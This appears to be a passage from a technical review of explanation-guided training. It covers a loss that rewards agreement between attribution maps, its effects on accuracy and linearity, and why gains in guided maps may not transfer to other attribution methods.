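Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, use no human target. Their loss compares two maps of the same model and rewards agreement:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} \;-\; \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big].$$

$E_1$ is the input gradient and $E_2$ is integrated gradients. $p$ is the ordinary correlation of their scores, and $s$ is the correlation of the scores' ranks, computed with a smooth approximation of the ranks. The plus sign before the second term in the published formula must be a mistake, because minimising that term would reward disagreement between the two explanations.

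The experiments used small networks trained on three tables with six or seven columns. On the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that input gradients and integrated gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Seven features make 21 pairs, so that agreement rose from about 12 pairs to 17. Two random rankings would agree on about half the pairs.

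Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, still above a linear model's 81.5%. With the ordinary correlation alone, it fell to 80.3%, below the linear model.

Agreement between two methods on one model is not the same as preservation of one method's map between two models. Let

$$f_{\text{old}}(x) = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_{\text{new}}(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 .$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the scores $(3, 1)$ for the old model and $(1, 3)$ for the new one, so all three methods show the same reversal in the ranking of the two features.

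Agreement could still support preservation. If $G$ is a model's gradient map, $P$ its LIME map on the same scale, and $d$ a distance between maps, then

$$d(P_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; d(P_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{new}}) + d(G_{\text{new}}, G_{\text{old}}) + d(G_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{old}}) .$$

A loss that preserves the gradient map reduces only the middle term. Training for agreement could reduce the first term, and also the last if the old model was trained the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured agreement within each model, not distances between models.

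They expected their loss to make models more linear. Integrated gradients, as they describe it, is the average gradient along a path, so it equals the gradient at the input if the gradient is constant. (The usual version also multiplies by the distance each feature moves, and then the two maps can differ even for a linear model.) To check, they plotted the model's score on the plane through three random test points. The contour lines became straighter as $\lambda$ grew, and the average error of a linear fit on such planes fell.

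Weight decay reduced the error of the linear fit by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that linearity alone is not enough. This is less certain because they measure the error in the units of the score. Halving a network's scores halves the error without making the network any more linear, and weight decay tends to shrink scores. But the strongest weight decay also lowered accuracy on electricity price data from 81.3% to 76.9%, more than halfway to the linear model's 73.3%, so that network probably did become simpler.

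In the retraining study by Meyer and colleagues, weight decay made gradient, LIME and SHAP maps more stable across retrained models. Here, the methods still disagreed about the same model when it was trained with weight decay. The two studies used different data, but together they suggest that making each method's maps more stable across models may not make the methods agree with each other.

A loss that rewards agreement might also produce uninformative maps. To test this, the researchers doubled the number of columns by adding columns of random numbers, then counted how often at least one of them appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%, and most other results were similar or better. But for SHAP on the housing data, the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%.

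### Why a change may not carry over

When a guided map improves and other maps do not, the model may have satisfied the loss without changing what it relies on, which Ferreira and colleagues call hacking the loss. Alternatively, the change may be real but appear in only some maps, because attribution methods measure different things. In general, an attribution map can change substantially while a model's behaviour does not.

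For last-layer attention, the first explanation is much more convincing, because three other kinds of map stayed the same and DecompX can detect greater reliance on the marked words. It rose by 18 points under strict rollout guidance.

There is no such clean comparison for gradient maps of images. The map losses changed accuracy and reliance on the object only slightly, which again supports the first explanation. But the sufficiency loss changed what the ResNet relied on, yet it also improved importance mass only modestly. So small gains in occlusion, LIME and SHAP on that benchmark are weak evidence that a network still uses the background.

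The two explanations also overlap for gradients, because successful training makes the network respond less to slight changes in the background, though not necessarily to its removal. The gradient map can therefore be trusted to show the effect of slight background noise, but predicting how the network will handle photographs with a different background requires knowing its response to large changes. In the image experiments, guiding the input gradient altered that response only a little.
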